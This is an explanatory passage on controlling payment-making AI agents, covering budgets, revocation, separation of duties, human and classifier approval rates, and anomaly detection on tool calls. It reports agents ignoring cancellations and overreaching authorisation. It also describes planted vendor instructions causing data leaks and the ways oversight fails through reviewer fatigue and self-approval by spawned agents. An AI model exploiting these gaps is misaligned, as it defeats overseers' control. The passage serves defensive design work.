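Reserving works only if the system checks the balance and sets the money aside as one indivisible step. Otherwise B could read the balance between A's check and A's reservation. The rule for each new request is

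paid + reserved + new amount ≤ €20,000

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the problem with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units for language model calls that cost 23 units each. With no lock on the budget, all three agents passed the check before any recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, they never exceeded 60. The trials were nearly identical, so the result shows how the fault works but not how often it happens. Khan also found the same pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue of overspending problems that developers had reported publicly.

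In that experiment, the reservation blocked a second simultaneous call, even though the two calls together would have cost only 46 units. The price of a call was not available in advance, so the software had reserved 31 units. Supplier payments avoid this problem because the amount is known before the money goes out.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which each track only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget, however carefully they check, because none of them can see the total. The company can keep one central record, as above, or divide the budget in advance. With €10,000 each, A and B could work without contacting each other and never exceed €20,000 together. But if B received two invoices for €6,000 each and A received none, B could pay only one, although the grant would have covered both.

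A limit on one grant also doesn't restrict further grants. Wei and Xiong point out that someone who splits a job into n tasks, each with a budget of B, can spend n × B. Two grants for the same supplier would allow €40,000. Wei and Xiong recommend also limiting each principal's total across all tasks, so the clerk's agents might share a weekly maximum.

### Expiry and revocation along a chain

When authority passes along a chain, the earliest expiry time applies. The transfer tool's credential stops working after five minutes, or sooner if the accounts agent's grant ends first. Short-lived credentials are useful because nobody has to remember to cancel them, but agents must keep requesting new ones during a long job.

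Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Cancelling the accounts agent's credential should also disable any authority the agent passed on. *AGENTCAP* therefore checks every link, from the newest back to the first, each time an agent uses the chain. It checks each link's signature and narrowing, and whether anyone has revoked it, and never reuses an earlier result.

A service needs up-to-date information about each link in the chain to know whether authority has been revoked. Kroehl's draft requires services to refuse a credential if they can't check whether it has been revoked, except for low-risk uses. But the September 2026 revision postpones network lookups until services have a safe way to make them. For now, a service that can't do the lookup has to refuse any credential that calls for one. This is safe, but it gives issuers a reason to omit support for revocation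 from their credentials.

Revoking a whole branch can also stop too much. If the invoice agent works for two clerks, cancelling one clerk's grant should stop the payments it makes for that clerk but not those it makes for the other.

### Work already under way

Suppose a manager cancels the grant on Wednesday because of a dispute with the supplier. By then the invoice agent may have queued a payment, a helper may be working on another server, and the bank may have accepted another payment but not yet completed it. Revocation affects each differently. Zhou and Zhang explain that it can block new requests, but stopping a request that another service has already accepted needs that service's cooperation, and information that has reached a recipient can't be recalled.

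Cancelling an agent's task does not guarantee that the agent stops. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in agent frameworks and protocols. Under MCP, the program receiving a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and A2A guarantees only an attempt. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

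Lost replies cause a related problem with shared budgets. Zhu and Wang describe a case that, with the numbers from request C, would go like this:

1. Agents A and B each have €10,000 of the grant. B pays an invoice for €9,500.
2. A sends a payment of €9,500 to the bank, but the bank's reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the controlling software assumes that A has failed and gives A's share to B.
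4. B pays another invoice for €9,500.
5. The bank completes A's payment, and the total reaches €28,500.

The software divided the budget correctly and still overspent, because it treated silence as proof that no payment had happened. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved until the bank confirms the outcome. In simplified form, the payment system's accounts must always satisfy

available + reserved + uncertain + paid + written off = €20,000

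After A's timeout, €9,500 would be uncertain, €9,500 paid and €1,000 available, so B's second payment would fail. If the bank never answers, the uncertain €9,500 stays unavailable until the grant ends. The clerk may then need a new grant to pay a genuine invoice, but the company would not exceed its limit by accident. Zhu and Wang tested the method with small formal models and simulated crashes, but have not evaluated it in live use.

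A retry can also pay the same invoice twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the bank can recognise a repeat. Ordinary programs retry the identical request, but an agent may, as Zhou and Zhang point out, change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. After a timeout on an €8,000 payment, it might send two payments of €4,000 with new identifiers, and the bank would not recognise them as repeats. The payment system could prevent this by tracking how much it has paid or may have paid against each invoice, whatever identifiers the agent uses.

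### Closing every route

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a way to tell when a cancelled grant can no longer cause anything to happen. The method in Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, has two main parts: a cut at the source of the authority and a fence at each place where an action takes effect. For the disputed supplier, it would work as follows:

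1. **The cut.** The company's central record marks the current version of the grant as retired. Nobody can issue or delegate anything more under it. The same step fixes the list of services to check and of messages that agents have already sent to one another.
2. **The fences.** Each service that can carry out an action, such as the payment system, records that the version is retired. From then on it refuses any action that depends on it, including one that an agent queued earlier. It lists separately whatever it accepted before the fence went up.
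3. **Shared work.** An agent that also has authority from someone else can continue a job only after a fresh decision that the other authority is sufficient without the retired grant. Changing the name on the job is not enough.
4. **The account.** Each service signs a report of what it has stopped, completed or passed on. The coordinator then matches every message sent with a message received, refused or expired.

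The matching matters because two services can both correctly report that they are idle while a message is in transit between them.

The result is one of three verdicts: the grant can cause no further actions, it can still cause them, or its status is unknown. A timeout never counts as success. If a service can't show what it is doing, the verdict remains "unknown".

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 prepared cases. In the central comparison, a worker had an action ready before it was told to cancel, acknowledged the cancellation, and then attempted the action.

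| What the controller did | Late actions that went through |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and put up a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked in one case where the system restarted and in another where a second process was using an old copy of the records. All 17 cases ended as expected from the design. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

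The researchers ran these tests locally with simulated services, and chose the cases to exercise their own design. One counterexample is enough to show that a cut alone is insufficient, so the results are good evidence for that. They are weak evidence about real deployments, where the hard part is getting every outside service to put up a fence and report honestly. The company can do this in its own payment system but probably can't make its bank do it, so the last reliable place to stop a payment is before the bank accepts it.

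### When the reason for a grant ends

These mechanisms all take effect only when somebody cancels the grant. Bucci wants a grant to end when the reason for it ends, even if nobody cancels it, and calls for standards to track the life of a task separately from the life of a credential. The draft describes AAuth, a proposed protocol, as a step in this direction because it gives the task, or "mission", its own record. But AAuth does not yet support delegation in which authority narrows at each step.

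A company could apply part of the idea without a new standard by linking each grant to the order or supplier record that justified it and having the payment system check that record before every payment. If the purchasing department put the supplier on hold, payments would stop even if nobody there knew an agent was making them. This works when the reason for a grant is already recorded, but it would not help with a task such as "keep an eye on our travel costs", which has no obvious end.

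Revocation also depends on a principal who is still able to revoke. For cases where illness or decline prevents that, Bucci proposes five states for the person behind a delegation, with different authority in each:

| State of the person | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under earlier instructions |
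| Impaired | Only what the person authorised in advance for this situation; new instructions wait |
| Unresponsive | Act under someone the person chose beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under a legally appointed representative, following the person's earlier wishes |

The states apply to every person in the chain, not just the first. If a department head delegates to a clerk who then falls ill, the agent's authority needs to be reviewed even though the department head is well.

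The difficult state is "impaired". Bucci suggests inferring it from signs such as how a person responds and whether their behaviour has changed, but accepts that who should make the judgement is an open legal question. Failing to recognise impairment lets a confused person give away their savings, while wrongly inferring it locks a competent person out of their own agent when they are trying to stop it. The second mistake would be less harmful if the agent refused new spending instructions but still accepted an order to stop.

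The company can avoid most of this guesswork for the accounts agent by suspending the clerk's grants when the personnel system records a long absence, and by naming a colleague who can cancel or renew them.

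## Approval chains and what approvers catch

Request B, the €8,000 payment to a recently changed account, still needs approval from someone other than the clerk. Companies use this check because they expect a second person to notice a fraud or mistake that the first missed. In recent experiments, people who approved agents' requests often missed dangerous ones, although how often depended largely on what they saw and how many requests they had already answered.

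### One person prepares, another releases

David Clark and David Wilson set out the reasoning for separation of duties in a 1987 paper on commercial and military computer security. They argued that the military mainly wanted its computers to keep secrets, whereas companies cared more about preventing fraud and error. Their example was a purchase in four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a company that doesn't exist and then pay it. If a different person does each step, the records should match what happened unless some of those people conspire.

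Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, worked out how a computer could enforce the rule for cheques. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and another clerk issues the cheque. The voucher carries its own short history, which might look like this after two steps:

```
prepare:  Tom
approve:  Dick
issue:    any clerk except Tom or Dick
```

The system blocks Tom from issuing this cheque, but he can still issue cheques that other clerks have prepared. He couldn't do that if the company banned anyone from holding both roles. A supervisor can also prepare a voucher in place of an absent clerk, but cannot then approve it.

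Sandhu adds that a supervisor who opened an account should not approve cheques charged to it. The company's rule on changed accounts excludes only the clerk from approving, so a colleague who had entered false bank details for the supplier could approve the first payment made using those details. The rule should also exclude whoever changed the details.

Banks have long had one employee enter a payment and another release it, but this doesn't always catch errors. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Quartz, two officials assigned to check the transaction missed the error, and a third employee caught it more than an hour later after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Lake (2025) reports in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that no money left the bank, and that Citigroup said there was no impact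 on the bank or the client.

In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the transfer. According to the trial court's 2021 opinion, all three believed that filling in one field in the payment software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, but the software required three. The software's warning that money would leave the bank didn't include the amount. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for Citibank (Mayer Brown, *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022).

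### Who may approve an agent's request

When an agent makes a request, neither the agent nor the person it works for should be able to approve it. Otherwise a clerk could have the agent prepare a payment and then release it without anyone else checking it. GitHub has a similar rule for its programming agent, Copilot. Many projects on GitHub require approvals before anyone can merge a proposed change, or pull request, into the main code. GitHub says a developer who asks Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number.

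An agent might also start a second agent and have it approve the request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests. *AuthorityLens* (2026) notes that adding an agent may only create another holder of the same authority, and that it protects the company only if both agents must act before anything happens. If a "reviewing" agent can also send payments itself, an attacker needs to mislead only one of the two.

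The payment system can use the delegation chain to check for this. It lists every person and agent whose authority lies behind the request, does the same for the approval, and rejects the approval if the lists overlap:

chain(request) ∩ chain(approval) = ∅

where ∅ means that no name is on both lists. For request B, the first list contains the accounts agent and the clerk.

| Who approves | Names behind the approval | Result |
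|---|---|---|
| A checking agent that the accounts agent started | Checking agent, accounts agent, clerk | Rejected |
| A checking agent that the clerk started | Checking agent, clerk | Rejected |
| A checking agent that the treasurer runs | Checking agent, treasurer | Accepted |

The lists name individuals, since everyone ultimately works for the same company. They should also include anyone who can rewrite an agent's instructions. Sandhu made a similar point about ordinary software in 1990. He thought a company should keep separate programs for preparing, approving and issuing a cheque, and make sure that no single programmer could modify all three. Some people had argued that one program could do all three steps once programs made the decisions.

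### Tying the approval to one exact action

An approval should cover one specific action and lapse if anything about that action changes. European payment law already works this way. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the rules for payment providers, confirming an online payment produces a code specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees. Providers must also protect the information the customer sees while confirming, the kind of protection that failed in the Bybit theft.

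Software projects have the same problem when someone adds code to a pull request after a colleague has approved it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that cancel earlier approvals when new changes arrive, or require approval of the latest change from someone who didn't make it. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, has a pattern in which one agent writes a program, another runs it, and the approval names the exact bytes to run.

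For request B, the company could do it like this:

1. The payment system writes a record with the supplier, the invoice, the amount, the new account number, the grant, a unique number and a deadline.
2. It shows the record to the approver on a screen that the agent can't alter, and calculates a digest of it.
3. The approver's confirmation includes the digest.
4. Just before paying, the system calculates the digest again from the payment it is about to make. It pays only if the digests match, the deadline hasn't passed and nobody has used this approval before.

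If the agent changes the account or splits the payment in two, the digests no longer match and the agent needs a new approval. The digest can't show whether the approver read the record or whether the new account belongs to the supplier.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published data on how people handle approvals. The study is much larger than Yan's experiment, but Anthropic was studying its own product, and the results support the change it was announcing.

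Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may also have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to repeated requests to approve single actions.

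Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not that their approvals were being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

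The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change.

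The testers had no stake in the code, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing harmful could happen. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, which was meant to be obvious, so the experiment doesn't show how well the testers or the classifier would catch subtle ones. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. But in an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked only 0.4%. The 13.6% is harder to apply to a finance department, where an approver may know the supplier and sees fewer requests.

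### Approval fatigue

The decline over a session is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or having flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that file contains. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these numbers don't show how often review fails.

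Approvals given out of fatigue can also become permanent rules. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had clicked "don't ask again" for a type of shell command or used a mode that skips permission checks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. In Yan's experiment, people had personally approved most of the overreach that went ahead.

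Asking for fewer approvals can therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. It didn't test real people, but Anthropic's figures give a similar result. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, with five dangerous ones spread evenly among them:

- If one person reviews all 200, catching 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5% after that, the average is 8%. The person stops 0.4 dangerous actions a day.
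- If a filter sends the person only the 40 riskiest actions, and these include four of the dangerous ones, the person stops 17% of four, or about 0.7 a day.

The filter lets one dangerous action through unseen, but the person still catches more in total. An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Limiting how many approvals an agent can request in an hour would make it harder to wear reviewers down.

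### What a second approver adds

If one approver catches a share p of bad requests, and a second catches a share q of those the first one missed, together they catch

p + (1 − p) × q

Suppose each of the two approvers catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one approver's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses. Then q is also 13.6%, and together they catch 0.136 + 0.864 × 0.136, or about 25%. At this rate, catching 90% would take 16 independent approvers.

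Approvers often aren't independent. If they all look at the same false screen, as Bybit's signers probably did, the second approver adds almost no protection. The effect was the same at Citibank, where the three people saw accurate information but shared a wrong belief about the software. People may also read less carefully when they know a colleague will check after them.

In Anthropic's counts, the testers stopped six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 of 1,053. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people.

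The best way to make an approver independent is to give them different evidence. The Citigroup employee who caught the $81 trillion error was looking at account balances, while the two who missed it were checking the transaction. For request B, an approver who looks only at the same invoice as the clerk will probably believe it too. The approver could instead phone the supplier on a number the company had on file before the bank details changed. A fraudster who had faked the invoice and the email about the new account would then also have to intercept the call.

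### When a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow

Sometimes an approver can read a request carefully and still have no way to see what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user gives an agent some suppliers' invoices to reconcile. The agent may email the results to an outside auditor, but "summary totals only".
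2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions. It copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks normal. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. An email to a stranger would be a local violation, which the approver could recognise from the request alone.

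The same thing could happen with payments if the accounts agent combined two grants in the way Bucci warns about. It could change a supplier's bank details on Monday and ask to pay that supplier on Tuesday. Tuesday's approver would see a known supplier and the account on file, with no sign that the agent had entered the account number.

To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from. When an agent creates a file, the monitor assumes that it may contain anything from the files the agent used to make it:

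sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …

So report.csv inherits "raw invoice rows" as a source, whatever its name is. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

One study tested four ways of presenting requests to a human approver. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media communities, each used one version and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe.

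| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

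In the last version, a sentence above the buttons said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It didn't say whether this broke the rule. Approvers could open the log entries that the sentence was based on.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether spelling out the consequence helped further. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than people who saw the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues hadn't preregistered the analysis, and only 20 people used each version. Where a violation depended on links between several earlier steps, each group approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

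Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that half of the requests here were unsafe, which gave people reason to be suspicious. A finance approver might see one unsafe request in a thousand, so these rates may not apply in an office.

The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, blocking cut the number of unsafe actions carried out in 120 attacks from 52 to six for one agent, and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor depends on complete records, and when some were missing, the share of cumulative violations it caught fell from 86.2% to 63.8%.

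### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge what someone has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted text. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, and anything flagged goes to a slower check that reasons before it decides.

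In tests on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, the full classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't approved a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

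*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The checkers did better when the instructions stated exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. Permission to pay one supplier's approved invoices, up to €20,000 and until Friday, leaves a reviewer much less to interpret than "sort out the invoices".

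When one agent passes work to another, a reviewer watching the second agent sees an instruction that looks like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for, and again when the results come back.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue against relying on models for these decisions. Their main reasons are:

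- Users' instructions are often too vague to check an action against.
- Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, and a better model can't supply them.
- An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewing model in the same way.

They also pointed out that none of the 21 commercial systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument has weakened since Anthropic made its classifier the default. However, fixed rules still apply before the classifier, and Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

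Hiding planted text from the reviewer reduces the risk of a shared failure but doesn't remove it, because the agent could still turn the planted instruction into an action that looks reasonable. The point about missing facts seems the strongest, though it is a better argument for consulting the user than for adding an approver. A treasurer who approves a payment can judge whether the company should make it, but only the clerk who requested it knows what they meant, and the treasurer has to guess just as a model does. A company may therefore need the clerk to confirm that the payment is what they wanted, and somebody else to decide whether to allow it.

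Some companies already let an automated reviewer stand in for a required human one. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards a project's approval requirements, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes cancel the approval. A team could use it for documentation and still require a person for the code that sends payments. The team should also prevent Copilot from supplying the required approval for a change it wrote.

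### Which requests should go to a person

A rough way to choose is to estimate how much a review would save:

expected saving = chance the request is bad × loss if it goes through × chance the approver catches it

Suppose, with invented odds, that one in 10,000 payments like request A is fraudulent, and that a bored approver catches 13.6% of them. Reviewing an €8,000 payment then saves about 11 cents on average, less than the approver's time costs. If one in 50 payments to a recently changed account is fraudulent, and a phone call to the supplier catches 90% of those, reviewing a payment of the same size saves €144 on average.

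| Kind of request | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| A routine payment within every limit | Fixed rules |
| Many technical steps that someone could compare with a clear instruction | An automated reviewer, with a person for the ones it can't settle |
| A payment to a new or recently changed account | A person who checks with the supplier separately |
| A larger grant, or a change that nobody can undo | A person with authority over it, usually after an automated check |

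Reviewing finished work can replace many small approvals if the company can delay the effects until the review. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as usual, with fewer interruptions. A finance department could hold ordinary payments until the afternoon and have one person compare the batch with the approved invoices. This doesn't work for leaks, because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it to someone.

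A person who does have to decide should see what the principal asked for, exactly what will happen, and what led up to it. For request B, the screen might say:

```
Instruction:  pay this supplier's approved invoices
Payment:      €8,000 to account 5520, for invoice 318
History:      account changed yesterday by user 204;
              earlier payments went to account 4471
Not checked:  nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier
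To do:        call the supplier on the number held since 2023
```

The payment system should fill in the approval screen from its own records, because a summary by the agent could repeat whatever misled the agent. The line about what nobody has checked matters most, since a tidy screen can make an unconfirmed account look safe.

The company can also measure how well its approvers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. If the finance department plants 20 false account changes over a year and its approvers stop only five, it needs a different check more than another approver. The payment system has to recognise the planted requests and refuse to pay them, even when someone approves them.

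## Comparing a request with past behaviour

Request D satisfies every rule the company has written. It is suspicious only because the agent has never paid anyone at 03:00 or from that machine, and a system can detect this only if it has a record of what the agent normally does.

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's normal activity and treating departures from it as possible signs of a break-in. Card companies later scored purchases in a similar way, so that an unusual place or amount could trigger a call to the cardholder. Security teams also began to profile devices, servers and service accounts, which vendors now sell as "user and entity behaviour analytics". The method suits agents because their tool calls are easy to log, but most of the evidence about it still comes from people and ordinary programs.

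### How to build a baseline

The history should come from systems that the agent cannot edit. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for employee logins developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The design records the time, device, browser, application, login method and outcome of each attempt, and compares new logins with those from the last 14 days. For the accounts agent, the payment system could add the amount, the payee and the clerk who set the task.

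A new request can then get several scores. The simplest is novelty, which is whether a value, such as a machine or a payee, has appeared in the last 14 days at all. For values that have appeared before, Ghantasala and colleagues measure rarity:

rarity = −ln((n + 1) / (N + K))

The score for a value is −ln((n + 1)/(N + K)), where n is how often the value has occurred, N is the number of past events and K is the number of possible values. Suppose the agent made 400 payments in 14 days, of which 60 fell between 10:00 and 11:00 and none between 03:00 and 04:00. With 24 possible hours, a payment at 10:30 scores −ln(61/424), or 1.9, and one at 03:00 scores −ln(1/424), or 6.0.

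Volume scores compare recent activity with the usual rate. An agent that averages four payments an hour and suddenly makes 30 would stand out, even if each payment looked normal.

The order of actions can matter too. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a model that flags any event that is not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two events. If the accounts agent always matches an invoice with a delivery before paying, such a model might flag a payment that follows a change of bank details instead. The model does not use the time between events, so it would give the same steps the same score whether they took a minute or a day.

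An agent that has behaved oddly since its first day will look normal against its own history. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore also compare each user with others in the same role:

peer score = (user's value − peers' median) / (1.4826 × peers' typical distance from that median)

The "typical distance" is itself a median, so one extreme peer doesn't distort it, and the constant puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. If similar agents make a median of 40 payments a day, typically within five of that, an agent that makes 70 scores 30 / 7.4, or about 4, where 7.4 is five times the constant. It is unclear how much peer scores help, because when Ghantasala and colleagues removed them from their own test, one measure of detection improved and another got worse. Their data had no job roles, so they grouped users by similar activity instead.

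The system also needs a learning period before its scores are useful. Canale used 12 hours in a simulation, but a real finance department would need a period that includes at least one month-end. Anything an attacker does during this period becomes part of the baseline for normal behaviour. An attacker's actions can also enter the baseline later as it updates, so Ghantasala and colleagues leave flagged events out until someone has investigated them.

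### Adding up weak signals

An odd hour is weak evidence, and so is a new machine. Canale combines such signals with a formula known as noisy-OR:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − signal 1) × (1 − signal 2)

If request D scores 0.4 for its unusual hour and 0.5 for its new machine, its combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Canale's system raises an alert when the combined risk is at least 0.7 and there are either two separate signals or one of at least 0.5, so request D would just trigger one. Risk halves every six hours. If the system had detected the unusual hour six hours before the new machine, the hour would count for only 0.2, and the combined risk of 0.6 would not trigger an alert.

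The formula treats the signals as independent, which they may not be. A single harmless change, such as moving the agent to a server with the wrong clock setting, could produce both signals. A combined risk of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of theft, and Canale warns that these scores only rank alerts.

Canale also discounts signals from rules that fire often. A signal of strength s from a rule that fires f times a day counts as

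weight = s / (1 + f/10)

so a signal of 0.8 from a rule that fires 30 times a day counts for only 0.2. This matters a great deal. In Canale's simulation, plain noisy-OR found 10% of attacks before it had raised ten false alarms a day, while the discounted version found 49%.

### Learning the normal sequence of an agent's tool calls

In October 2025, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, applied behavioural baselines to AI agents. Their system learns which tools an agent normally calls, in what order and under what conditions. It reads the calls from a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of their two test agents directs patients to hospital departments:

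1. The system assigns each tool to a level, based on the order of calls in normal traces. (A trace is the record of one task's tool calls.) Tools that can swap places share a level. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, for instance, the agent may look up orthopaedics or psychiatry first.
2. It splits each trace into short units, such as reading the symptoms, recommending a department and fetching the orthopaedics checklist.
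3. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics.
4. When a new trace arrives, the system checks whether each unit has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether the rule's conditions hold. A failure at either point flags the trace.

The other test agent files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences of calls. In the other half, the agent used a familiar sequence wrongly, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

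They report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of abnormal traces that the system catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a low value for either part lowers the score. The paper's introduction reports a higher score for the purchasing agent, but its detailed results report a higher score for the clinic. Those results used DeepSeek-V3. The weakest model tested, Gemma 3 27B, scored only 0.81 for the clinic and 0.74 for purchasing.

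The learned rules helped. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to find abnormal traces without them, it scored about 0.85 for both agents. Splitting traces into units also helped, since the clinic's score fell to 0.76 without it.

For the purchasing agent, the system caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 of the 150 familiar sequences that had something wrong in them. A fraudulent payment would often belong to the second group, because an agent can pay a false invoice using the same steps as for a real one.

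Liu and colleagues also tested the system on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's testers planted 140 disruptions to the agent's usual sequence of steps, and the system caught 132. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the final verification. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test. All three agents followed largely fixed procedures, so the method may raise many more false alarms for an agent that invents a new plan for each task.

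### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can have good scores and still produce mostly false alarms, because unauthorised actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unauthorised. A detector catches 90% of the unauthorised actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

- real alerts: 90% of 10 = 9
- false alerts: 1% of 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only about 9 of the 1,009 daily alerts are real. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 34 hours of work a day, and reviewers who see about 111 false alarms for every real one will probably stop looking carefully.

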